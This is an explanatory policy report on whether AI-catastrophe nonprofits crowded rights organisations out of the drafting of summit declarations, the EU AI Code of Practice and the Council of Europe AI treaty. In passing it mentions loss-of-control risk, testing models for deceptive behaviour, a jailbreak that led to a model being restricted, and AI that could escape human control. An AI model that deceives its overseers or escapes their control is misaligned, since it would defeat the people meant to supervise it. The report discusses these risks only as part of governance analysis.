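# Rights organisations and catastrophic-risk nonprofits in the drafting of international AI texts

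## Who are the two camps, and how do they take part in writing international AI texts?

Since 2023, digital-rights and AI-ethics organisations have complained that well-funded nonprofits concerned with AI catastrophe took too many of the places and set too much of the agenda when governments prepared AI summits and codes of practice. The nonprofits reject the charge. The dispute is about which outside organisations get access to an international text while officials and experts are still writing it, and what they can do with that access.

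The complaint reached a wide public on 30 October 2023, two days before the British government opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. More than 100 organisations told Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in an open letter that the summit had marginalised the communities and workers whom AI affects most. Connected by Data, a British campaign group, coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group. It summed up the grievances in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023), saying that Big Tech dominated a "closed door event" and that the organisers cared more about speculative risks than about harms "in the here and now". Damini Satija of Amnesty International made much the same objection in the organisation's *Artificial intelligence summit must not ignore severe rights harms* (2023), warning against a summit led by "speculative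 discourses on 'existential threats'" and an agenda that favoured the tech industry.

Critics mainly blamed companies in both complaints. The complaints also concerned the nonprofits, because these groups had argued for putting catastrophe on the agenda and several had been invited.

### The two camps

In this report, a rights-focused organisation is a civil society body mainly concerned with AI's effect on human rights, equality, work, privacy or democracy. Examples are European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels network of digital-rights groups; Access Now, which campaigns on digital rights worldwide; AlgorithmWatch, a German and Swiss organisation that investigates automated decisions; and ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation based in London.

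Rights organisations' demands have stayed fairly constant, and they start from the people an AI system affects. In November 2021, 115 organisations called for an EU AI Act that put fundamental rights first. According to epicenter.works' *Civil society calls on the EU to put fundamental rights first* (2021), the drafters of that statement included EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, the European Disability Forum and PICUM, a network that works for undocumented migrants. Among other things, they wanted a way to update the Act's risk categories as new systems appeared. In March 2025 the signatories of Center for Democracy & Technology's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) protested that a draft EU code made measures against fundamental-rights risks, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images voluntary. Digital Watch's *Civil society urges stronger EU AI Act protections*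 reports that when the EU began amending the AI Act, ARTICLE 19 and more than 40 other groups objected to weaker safeguards for people subject to high-risk systems, for instance in biometric identification and education.

A catastrophic-risk nonprofit is mainly concerned with mass-casualty misuse of AI or loss of human control over it. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, describes its mission as steering transformative technology away from extreme, large-scale risks. The Center for AI Safety in San Francisco organised the one-sentence statement of May 2023 that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. SaferAI, in France, works on how AI companies measure and manage risk, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, in London, advises governments on extreme risks. These nonprofits tend to ask developers to act early by testing models for dangerous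 capabilities, setting limits on acceptable risk in advance, allowing outside checks, and protecting models from theft.

The definitions are based on an organisation's main concern, not on which risks it believes in. A definition that required rights organisations to dismiss catastrophic risks would exclude AlgorithmWatch, one of the best known. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks from highly powerful systems seriously, alongside present ones. They object to "analytic weaknesses" in arguments built on ideas such as superintelligence, which they think get in the way of effective governance.

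Some research supports this division. In *Between Fundamental Rights and Existential Risks*, a conference paper from the University of Amsterdam, Fenner analysed civil society organisations' policy and campaign documents on the AI Act to study how they tried to influence the law and why they chose the issues they did. In Brussels, traditional digital-rights groups presented fundamental rights as the most urgent matter for the Act, while newer groups that worked specifically on AI pushed for measures against existential risk.

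Fenner attributes the difference to the institutional, organisational and financial factors behind each group's work. For example, a hypothetical group with staff lawyers, years of experience in privacy campaigns and funding from human-rights foundations will probably read a new bill for its effect on rights. A group that donors set up to work on advanced AI will look for the clauses about advanced AI. If this is roughly right, the two groups could agree on every fact about how dangerous AI is and still propose different amendments.

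The study is a limited guide to the wider dispute because campaign documents show what organisations argued in public better than what they asked for in meetings. It also covers only Brussels during the AI Act, where there were unusually many digital-rights groups. Its contrast between older and newer organisations describes the groups there more reliably than it sorts organisations into camps, since the Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, is older than AlgorithmWatch, a rights group founded in 2016.

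### Four hard cases

Some organisations fit neither definition neatly. When an organisation's stated mission is too broad to show which camp it belongs to, the better test is what it focuses on when a draft is open for comment.

The Future Society is the hardest to classify. It describes its aim as aligning AI through better governance, which almost anyone in the field would support, and it convenes an annual roundtable on AI and the rule of law, a classic rights subject. But its European policy work has concentrated on the most capable models and on oversight of the companies that develop them, so this report classes it as a catastrophic-risk nonprofit. Pour Demain, a Swiss think tank with a presence in Brussels, belongs more clearly in the same camp because it works on both advanced AI and biosecurity.

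Joint letters are a poor way to sort these groups into camps. *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants in the EUs Code* (2025) appears on the website of 5Rights Foundation, a children's-rights organisation, but its footnotes cite the frontier safety frameworks of Meta, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and xAI. These frameworks deal with extreme risks and are standard reading for catastrophic-risk nonprofits.

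The Ada Lovelace Institute, in London, is a research institute, not a campaign group, and has studied both the testing of large models and their social effects. Its stated purpose, to make data and AI work for people and society, puts it on the rights-focused side. In European AI & Society Fund's *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations*, the institute praises the support it gets from that fund, which backs groups with expertise in social justice and digital rights. This funding also suggests a rights focus but doesn't prove it, since one foundation can pay for very different work.

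The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), in Washington, counts as rights-focused because of its work on drafts. A civil society statement it published during negotiations on the Council of Europe's treaty begins with decisions about "who is hired, who receives public benefits" and who goes to prison. CAIDP can look like a member of both camps because its founder, Marc Rotenberg, signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models.

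Any count of the two camps depends on judgments like these, and moving The Future Society to the other camp would change the totals somewhat. Many participants, such as universities, trade unions, general think tanks and companies, belong to neither camp.

### What a place in the process allows

People in this dispute often talk about "seats", and the word covers very different things.

Guests invited to a summit can speak in sessions and meet ministers and officials, but they have no formal power over the text. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for AI Safety as guests, along with the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League. None of them signed anything on behalf of the summit. According to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, 28 governments signed the Bletchley Declaration. If a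 guest changed the declaration's wording, it did so by persuading a government, quite possibly before the summit began.

Observers have a more regular place in the negotiations. The Committee on Artificial Intelligence negotiated the AI treaty of the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* says the committee included civil society and research institutions as observers. The Council of Europe let them attend "without the right to vote and without defrayal of expenses", so a small organisation had to find the money to send someone. Access Now and AlgorithmWatch were on the observer list.

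Observers could attend and comment in the plenary sessions. They could not join the drafting group, which the committee restricted to potential signatories, as AlgorithmWatch's *Civil society observers call for an effective Council of Europe Convention* explains. AlgorithmWatch and six other groups therefore had to press their case by public statement.

The EU's code of practice for AI companies had its own arrangement. Its main forum was a plenary that divided into four working groups. According to European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, nearly 1,000 participants attended the opening session in September 2024, and they could comment on each draft in meetings or in writing within two weeks. A plenary participant could therefore propose exact wording, which is more than a summit guest could count on doing. Nobody had to accept it. By the end the European Commission counted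 over 1,400 participants and more than 1,600 written submissions, so each comment had a good deal of competition. ("Observer" meant something else in this process: the term covered public bodies and agencies from around the world.)

The companies that offer the models had closer access to the drafting than other plenary participants. According to the European Commission, they also had dedicated workshops in every drafting round, where they could discuss the text directly with the chairs. The law makes a similar distinction. Under Article 56(3) of the AI Act, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces on its website about the Act, the EU may invite those companies "to participate in the drawing-up" of a code, while civil society organisations "may support the process". The explanatory text in the European Commission's *Recital 116* gives civil society organisations a weaker role, since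 officials "could, where appropriate, consult" them. In March 2025, after the third draft was out, the European Commission (2025) announced that the chairs planned to invite civil society organisations to workshops as well.

Chairs and drafters write the text. For the EU code, the AI Office, the Commission unit in charge of the process, appointed thirteen independent experts to do this. They read the submissions and decided which to use. For a treaty, the nearest equivalent is a state's delegate in the drafting group. One drafter may have more influence on the text than fifty plenary participants, so a count that adds the two groups together will be misleading.

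### What kind of text it is

How much a place in the drafting matters also depends on the legal force of the final text. A declaration, such as Bletchley's, is a political promise between governments that no court or regulator enforces. A statute, such as the EU AI Act, binds the people and companies it covers. A treaty binds the states that ratify it and usually applies to companies through those states' own laws.

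The treaty is the Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The 46 Council of Europe members, the EU and 11 other states took two years to draft it, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). The Council of Europe (2026) calls it the first legally binding international treaty of its kind and counted 21 signatories in June 2026. The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. The Council of Europe (2026) reported that the EU ratified it on 15 May 2026.

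The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, with more force than a promise but less than a law. It makes sense only alongside the AI Act, which sets rules for general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines these as models of "significant generality" that can competently perform many distinct tasks and that others can build into their own products. The models behind chatbots are a familiar example. The company that offers such a model is its provider, and every provider has duties on documentation and copyright.

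Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risk. The law defines this as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the chain of companies that build on the model. The Commission presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

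That definition covers the concerns of both camps. It names fundamental rights, and its link to the most advanced capabilities suits arguments about catastrophe. The Code's drafters had to turn the definition into a list of things for companies to check, and how they did so became the camps' sharpest dispute over wording.

The Code has three chapters: transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The third applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a company that signs this chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other systemic risks, including those to fundamental rights.

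Signing the Code is optional, but Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets its legal duties under the Act. CSET describes the benefit of signing as a "presumption of conformity", which overstates it. The Code's own objectives, reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, include the caveat that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". Signatories get a simpler route to showing compliance, with regulators mainly checking whether they keep to the Code.

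That route has mattered more since 2 August 2026, when the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models took effect. The EU's amendments to the AI Act that summer postponed other parts of the law but did not delay these rules, according to the National Law Review. Under the amended text from the Council of the EU (2026), the Commission judges whether a code adequately covers the Act's duties, taking "utmost account" of the opinion of a board of member states. An organisation that gets its wording into the Code can therefore influence what a regulator expects of a company, which wording in a summit declaration cannot do by itself.

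### The processes, by date

- **April 2022 to May 2024:** the Council of Europe's committee negotiates the Framework Convention, which opens for signature in September 2024.
- **1 and 2 November 2023:** AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park.
- **21 and 22 May 2024:** AI Seoul Summit, with South Korea and the United Kingdom as joint hosts, as listed in UK government's *AI Seoul Summit programme* (2024).
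- **July 2024 to July 2025:** drafting of the EU Code of Practice, from the call for participants to the final text of 10 July 2025.
- **February 2025:** AI Action Summit, Paris.
- **February 2026:** AI Impact Summit, New Delhi.

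## What does the crowding-out charge claim, and how do the accused answer it?

Critics seldom make the crowding-out charge all at once. They object to a guest list, a draft or a funder, and someone who shares one of these objections may reject the next. Put together, the objections amount to five premises:

1. Catastrophic-risk nonprofits, and people close to them, hold a disproportionate share of the places from which outsiders can influence AI policy.
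2. Their framing, meaning their choice of which harms count, sets the agenda.
3. Money explains both the places and the framing.
4. Places and attention are scarce, so one camp's gain is the other's loss.
5. The result suits AI companies.

AlgorithmWatch comes closest to asserting all five, in the position paper by Loi and colleagues. Other critics usually stop at one or two.

The Bletchley letter mostly blamed companies when it came to who got places. The charge is aimed more clearly at the nonprofits' own circle in Brussels. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, wrote that many officials in the AI Office's safety unit have "effective altruism links". Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members rank AI among the gravest risks to humanity. "Links"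 could mean anything from a former employer to a student reading group, and an official doesn't hold a post on behalf of a nonprofit.

Loi and colleagues offer a more specific case from Washington. Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in effective altruism, ran a fellowship that placed Max Katz in Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. The case shows a funder paying for a position in a senator's office, but it doesn't show what Katz advised or that the fellowship played any part in Heinrich's selection.

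On framing, Bertuzzi wrote that a catastrophe-focused agenda "holds increasing sway" in the AI Office, while AlgorithmWatch complains that superintelligence gets "outsized attention" when existing models already need governing. Lazaro Cabrera, Harris and Caroli made a narrower criticism of the Code of Practice, which two of them helped draft. They objected to "faulty logic" in the text that limited what developers would have to do about human-rights risks.

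AlgorithmWatch also makes the claim about money, saying that longtermism and effective altruism "receive outsized resources" because they fit Silicon Valley's ambitions. Its main figure, $336 million from Open Philanthropy, is for AI safety research rather than for sending people to drafting meetings.

The rest of the charge depends on scarcity. Loi and colleagues assert it when they say that treating speculative disasters as calculable "redirects attention and resources away from AI's concrete harms today". If there were room for both camps, a nonprofit could win a place without displacing anyone. Speaking time in a plenary is clearly scarce, but public concern may not be, since people in survey experiments who read headlines about AI catastrophe did not become less worried about present harms. A list of risks that companies must assess also has no fixed length, so drafters who included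 biological weapons could have added discrimination too, unless something other than the nonprofits was keeping the list short.

### The separate complaint about companies

A second complaint, easily confused with the crowding-out charge, is that companies crowd out everyone else, including catastrophic-risk nonprofits.

The fullest version is *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation of the EU Code by the Brussels campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, working with the German group LobbyControl. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) brought its findings to a wider audience and quoted critics of the process from both camps. Dinah van der Geest of ARTICLE 19 said that the organisers treated civil society's input as "secondary at best". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said the Commission's approach was "disproportionately benefiting Big Tech", and an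 unnamed source at an AI governance nonprofit said that civil society organisations "have felt drowned out". As the drafting neared its end, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) also accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies privileged access.

Companies disagreed. Google told the Commission that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Google had a point about headcount, since CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, by Laura Caroli, puts industry at roughly a fifth of participants. But developers also had separate workshops with the chairs, so the other stakeholders' majority in the plenary gave them less influence than it suggests.

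The same complaint applies beyond the Code. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) reports that civil society groups make up only 9% of the members of JTC21, the European committee writing technical standards for AI. When the Commission proposed to loosen its digital laws, Amnesty International's *How EU proposals to “simplify” tech laws will roll back our rights* (2026) blamed "powerful corporations". LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll back of digital rights* also blamed them, and compared the proposals with the industry's lobbying positions.

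The two complaints call for different remedies. If catastrophic-risk nonprofits took places that rights organisations would otherwise have had, officials should balance the invitations. But excluding the nonprofits would have done little for rights organisations if companies limited what any outsider could achieve. One civil society participant in the Code told Corporate Europe Observatory that officials wanted to give companies "enough to get them to sign". On that account, both camps depended on the companies' limited willingness to accept demands.

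### AlgorithmWatch's argument, step by step

AlgorithmWatch published its position paper criticising effective altruism and longtermism in September 2025, with the philosopher Michele Loi as lead author. The paper defines longtermism as the idea that the far-future effects of our actions should dominate decisions relative to present concerns. This is the strong version, and some people use the word for the milder view that future people matter, which Loi and colleagues accept.

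Loi and colleagues start with technological determinism. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2025 that the company was confident it knew how to build artificial general intelligence, a system with general human-level abilities. Once people assume such a system is coming, Loi and colleagues argue, they stop asking what kinds of AI a society wants and who should build them, and ask only how to make it share human values.

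This fits Altman well but not many catastrophic-risk campaigners, because someone who demands a pause must believe that a pause is possible. The paper's own example of pessimistic determinism is an article whose title calls for shutting down AI development, written by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky would have little reason to ask governments to stop superintelligence if he thought it was inevitable.

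The authors next object to false precision, contrasting two kinds of probability. A coin's chance of landing heads comes from repeated trials, while the chance of human-level AI by some date comes from expert opinion. They cite a researcher who put the risk of existential catastrophe at about 5% by 2070 and also called such estimates "highly-unstable". They think the number makes a guess look authoritative.

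They are right about the guess, but officials may not be able to do without one. Insurers and defence planners also have to make decisions about events with no record of past frequencies, and a drafter who leaves a risk out of a code has in effect judged it small or not worth the trouble. The sensible response to an unstable estimate is probably to check whether the decision would still make sense if the estimate were badly wrong.

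Loi and colleagues add that calculations favour risks with short, easily modelled causal chains. They sketch a longer chain in which human-rights violations erode democracy, eroded democracies fail to cooperate, and the world then cannot deal with existential threats. They think this path to collapse is about as plausible as misaligned AI and gets far less attention. They admit that the claim about bias needs empirical research. Their argument defends rights work partly as a way to prevent catastrophe.

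Their third objection is that a policy aimed at preventing extinction only looks politically neutral, because nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad. It is easier to write down trillions of future lives than to put a figure on dignity, and the authors say other moral views then lose weight "because they are less mathematically tractable". This seems to me the best of the three objections for anyone writing rules, since drafters like things they can count.

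Loi and colleagues conclude that present and long-term concerns could in principle support each other, but not while longtermists keep their method, because "one framework is designed to override the other".

### Does worry about catastrophe need longtermism?

The override comes from multiplying the probability of an outcome by how much is at stake, which gives its expected value. Suppose the future could hold 10^15 people, a number chosen only for illustration, and a policy lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion. The policy is then worth a million lives in expectation. Assuming a larger future population raises that figure without limit, until no programme for people alive today can match it.

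If only the roughly 8 billion people alive today are counted, the same policy is worth eight lives, fewer than a modest public-health project would save. Without future generations in the calculation, tiny probabilities no longer outweigh everything else.

At larger probabilities, the argument doesn't depend on counting unborn people. If the 5% estimate is fifty times too high, the remaining 0.1% chance of killing everyone now alive still comes to 8 million expected deaths. Someone who gives no weight to unborn people could reasonably want rules against that. (This is a simplification, because existential catastrophe can also mean a permanent loss of human control in which people survive.) But the figure measures the size of the danger, not how much of it a clause in a code would remove, and nobody has a good estimate of that. A rights measure that reliably helps millions of people could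 still do more good.

So the two sides can agree on the value of future generations and still disagree about how likely catastrophe is, how soon it might come and whether the proposed rules would work.

Most public warnings about AI take this nearer form. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) records that Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, told the US Congress in 2023 that AI could enable bioweapons within two or three years. He later spoke of "threats to the lives of millions of people". These warnings concern people who are alive now, even if the dates are open to doubt.

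Draft laws set even lower thresholds for harm. A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in 2026 would let the government block a model over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). A threshold of 50 people can be justified without appealing to the welfare of trillions of descendants.

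AlgorithmWatch partly concedes the point here. In a note on hiring at Anthropic and OpenAI, Loi and colleagues write that both companies "appropriately prioritize" tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and call these measures justified. They also describe emotional manipulation of users as an immediate risk. The Code's four compulsory risks include both these dangers and manipulation, although its idea of manipulation may not match theirs exactly. Of the four, they are most likely to consider loss of control speculative. Concern about it doesn't require longtermism either, but it does require a belief about what AI systems will soon be able to do, which many people in the rights camp don't share.

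The appeal to rights also proves less than it seems to. Loi and colleagues treat rights as side-constraints, the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for limits on what anyone may do to a person, whatever the benefit to others. Such limits forbid a government to spy on dissidents for the sake of safer AI, but they don't determine how many hours a committee should spend on bioweapons and how many on biased hiring software.

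A worry remains about motives. Caroli, writing for CSIS, calls one faction in the Code process "Effective altruists or long-termists", and some of its donors and staff may well hold the strong view. An organisation can make a near-term case in public and still give up a clause on discrimination to save one on loss of control when forced to choose. AlgorithmWatch's argument is a good reason to watch for such trades, but showing that they happened would require evidence from the negotiations.

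### What the accused answer

The nonprofits' simplest reply is that catastrophes violate rights too. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life, and the European Court of Human Rights has held that states must take reasonable steps against some known dangers to life as well as refrain from killing. An engineered epidemic would be a human-rights disaster. This is a sound reason to cover catastrophe in a rights-based text, but not to make protections against discrimination optional in the same text.

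Rights organisations have also cited work commissioned at the Bletchley summit, which many of them had criticised, as evidence of existing harms. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) quotes the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, which governments commissioned there, as finding that several harms "are already well established", among them scams, sexual images made without consent and biased outputs.

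Another reply is that some dangers cross borders and need international rules. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI in the United States, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, and called inadequate safety "a global problem, not a regional one". In the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos of SaferAI presented the Code as a step towards a global standard for managing the risks of the most advanced models. Chatham House also saw value in the Code beyond Europe, especially for models with systemic risk.

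It makes sense to deal with a pathogen internationally and with one city's welfare software in that city's courts, but many rights harms also cross borders. A model that produces sexual images of real people does so wherever it is sold, and one country's regulator can't do much about a developer on another continent. The argument that a risk is global justifies having an international text, but it doesn't determine which harms the text should cover.

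The nonprofits can also argue that the two camps often want the same things from companies. According to CSIS, civil society organisations in the Code process were trying to make the obligations "stricter and more detailed" while industry pushed back. Some of the two camps' concerns have also converged. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index flagged military use of AI as an emerging current harm. Companies that once broadly prohibited military work now seek it, a change that Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, remarked on in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

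### Does talk of catastrophe serve AI companies?

Loi and colleagues argue that longtermist ethics "conveniently focuses on risks that don't threaten current business models". In their view, companies keep their profits if AI stays under control, and profits no longer matter if it doesn't. Paying for safety research also lets companies look responsible while they avoid answering for present harms. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, similarly argues that Anthropic has concentrated on future catastrophes since its first safety policy and used a "veneer of safety" as marketing.

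Among opponents of regulation, the technology investor David Sacks accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic uses fear to win rules so strict that only it can easily meet them, as Fortune (2026) reported. AlgorithmWatch, by contrast, fears that talk of catastrophe leaves companies with too little regulation.

Fears about misuse have already affected one company's business, which counts against the idea that such risks have no near-term commercial effect. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and the US government restricted it within days, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* says the government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, which Anthropic called "narrow". Anthropic announced the model's return on 30 June.

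Companies also lobby against the rules that catastrophic-risk nonprofits want. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) found that Big Tech largely succeeded in keeping requirements for foundation models, the large models that others build products on, out of the AI Act. While the Code was being drafted, developers resisted mandatory outside assessment of models before release. Longtermist groups wanted it, and according to CSIS, Amodei did too.

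But companies didn't resist all the rules equally. A nonprofit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry's resistance on external evaluation and risk mitigation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". Google and Microsoft also asked, in identical wording, for large-scale illegal discrimination to become an optional risk. The investigation describes no similar campaign to remove bioweapons from the list. One anonymous remark and two lobbying papers are weak evidence, but they support a modest version of AlgorithmWatch's point, that companies disliked rules about catastrophe less than they disliked some other rules.

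Anthropic's draft bill then turned many of its allies against it. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would require the government to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety and civil rights. The company most associated with warnings about catastrophe therefore wanted relief from the kinds of rules that catastrophic-risk nonprofits favour. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode was "viscerally angry". Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state laws.

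On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety and its allies published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories declared that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. The organisers also objected to Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). By 24 November, more than 1,000 people had signed (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). Anthropic answered that it wants to get companies to compete on safety (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*).

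Nonprofits that served the industry would be unlikely to attack one of its largest companies just before a record share sale. But the attack is much weaker evidence about 2023, when the Center for AI Safety was collecting signatures from Amodei and three other Anthropic co-founders for its statement on extinction. Nolan describes Anthropic and the safety community as close allies for most of the company's history. A quarrel three years later doesn't show that their alliance had no influence on the early summits.

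The signatories also concede much of what AlgorithmWatch and Khlaaf had argued. They say Anthropic "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public", and accuse it of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". A company can profit from talk of catastrophe even if the nonprofits that promoted it are sincere and get nothing from the company in return.

The statement's signatories come from groups that usually disagree about AI. Tegmark signed it, as did Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risk of losing control of AI. So did Émile P. Torres, one of longtermism's best-known critics, and Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law. Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible, also signed, presumably for other reasons. None of the signatories named on the statement's website lists an affiliation with EDRi, Access Now, AlgorithmWatch or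 ARTICLE 19.

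## Who was invited to the AI summits, and what was put on their agendas?

The crowding-out charge is first about who got places at the summits. Bletchley Park is the best summit to test it on, because the British government published the names of the organisations it expected to attend.

Before the summit opened, rights organisations complained to Sunak about its focus on speculative risks and called civil society's part in it "selective and limited". Their letter of 30 October 2023, which the TUC published in full, listed existing harms, such as employers firing workers by algorithm, lenders profiling applicants by postcode and police forces using discredited software to predict crime. The signatories wanted an "equal seat at the table" for the communities most exposed. They argued that dealing with present harms would prepare governments for future ones, which they did not ask Sunak to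 ignore.

Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* lists large trade union bodies among the letter's signatories, including the International Trade Union Confederation, which represents 191 million workers, and the American AFL-CIO, which represents 12.5 million. Amnesty International, Privacy International, ARTICLE 19 and Access Now signed, according to Connected by Data. Mozilla and the AI Now Institute also signed, although both had places at the summit. Neither the letter nor the coordinators' comments on it mention a catastrophic-risk nonprofit.

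### The organisers' reasons

The UK government limited the summit to around 100 participants to keep the discussion "small and focused". UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023) reported that Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the event, also cited the size of the venue. He planned to divide the places roughly between ministers, chief executives, academics and civil society. He meant to admit only companies "building the most powerful models", so that others could question them.

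The government put two kinds of risk on the agenda, misuse (such as help with a biological or cyber attack) and loss of control over advanced systems. It accepted that AI could also spread misinformation, discriminate and automate jobs on a large scale, but held that existing international processes and each country's own policymaking could best deal with these risks. It mentioned the OECD, the G7's Hiroshima process and the Council of Europe, which was then negotiating the Framework Convention. A summit on the same subjects would have duplicated their work. Computer Weekly reported Sunak as arguing that nobody needed to lose sleep over existential risk yet, but that the consequences would be very serious if it materialised.

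Dividing the work like this is reasonable if the other forums do their share. Britain's own share looked small, since Sunak said in the same speech that his government would not rush to regulate. Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues (2026) also point out in *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* that the technology executives who come to AI summits ignore other global governance meetings. Sending the issue of discrimination to the OECD therefore meant discussing it without those executives.

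The organisers did put some present harms on the agenda. Four of the eight roundtables on the first day were about risks. According to the UK government's programme, three of these covered misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability and loss of control, while the fourth covered the effects of advanced AI on society, including election disruption, bias, crime and inequality.

Marietje Schaake of Stanford University chaired the fourth roundtable. Her group concluded that known systems were "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality", according to the chairs' summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The group on loss of control thought that current models posed no existential risk, but that nobody had enough evidence to rule one out for future models. Four of the eight chairs were ministers or government advisers, and none came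 from a catastrophic-risk nonprofit.

The UK government also counted 24 pre-summit events, where participants raised deepfakes, fraud, discrimination and job losses. But the priorities changed little. In the chair's statement at the end of the summit, the government recorded that participants found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability "particularly pressing", and that they also had a substantive discussion of wider social effects.

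### Counting the Bletchley list

The UK government's list of confirmed attendees has 46 entries under "Academia and civil society". Sorting them by main concern gives the following result.

| Group | Entries | Which |
|---|---|---|
| Rights-focused | 5 | Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute, Algorithmic Justice League, Centre for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla Foundation |
| Catastrophic-risk | 6 | Alignment Research Center, Centre for AI Safety, Centre for the Governance of AI, Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Concordia AI, Future of Life Institute |
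| Doubtful | 5 | African Commission on Human and People's Rights, Collective Intelligence Project, Open Philanthropy, RAND Corporation, Real ML |
| Neither | 30 | Mostly universities, national academies, general think tanks and public research bodies |

Open Philanthropy is hard to classify because it funds other organisations, though its funding makes it an obvious candidate for the catastrophic-risk camp. RAND is a general think tank that also studies whether AI could help someone plan a biological attack. The African Commission is an intergovernmental body and would fit better beside the United Nations. The Collective Intelligence Project works on giving the public a say in AI, and Real ML joined a statement by rights-minded attendees. Assigning each doubtful entry to its likelier camp puts eight organisations in each.

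Two more names complicate this. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and Conjecture, a start-up whose founder campaigns about extinction, appear among the industry entries. Adding both would put the catastrophic-risk side ahead by eight to five, or by ten to eight with the doubtful cases. (Conjecture is a company, so strictly it doesn't belong in a count of nonprofits.)

By any of these counts, the nonprofits made up a small part of the list. If the government had given all six places that clearly went to them to rights organisations instead, about 90 of the letter's signatories would still have been left out. Companies had far more places. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) counted 40 entries for industry and related organisations, half headquartered in the United States. They included Sony, Salesforce and the trade association techUK, none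 known for building the most powerful models, so Clifford's rule had evidently been relaxed. No trade union was on the list.

The six-to-five split favoured the catastrophic-risk nonprofits more than it appears to, because they came from a much smaller field. Few such nonprofits existed anywhere in 2023, so six was a good share of them, whereas rights organisations and unions could assemble more than 100 signatories in a few weeks. The organisers could reply that they had called a meeting on catastrophic risk and invited the specialists. That is a fair reply, but it shifts the argument from the guest list to the choice of subject.

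The list doesn't show how that choice was made. The government fixed the scope before sending out invitations, so anyone who influenced it did so earlier, in conversations with no attendance record. The list also counts organisations, not people. Including governments and international bodies, it has 120 entries, more than the cap of about 100 participants, and it dates from before the event. In January 2024 the UK government told Parliament that a more detailed list was still to come. Attending the first day didn't guarantee a place in the smaller group of governments, companies and experts that Sunak met on the second.

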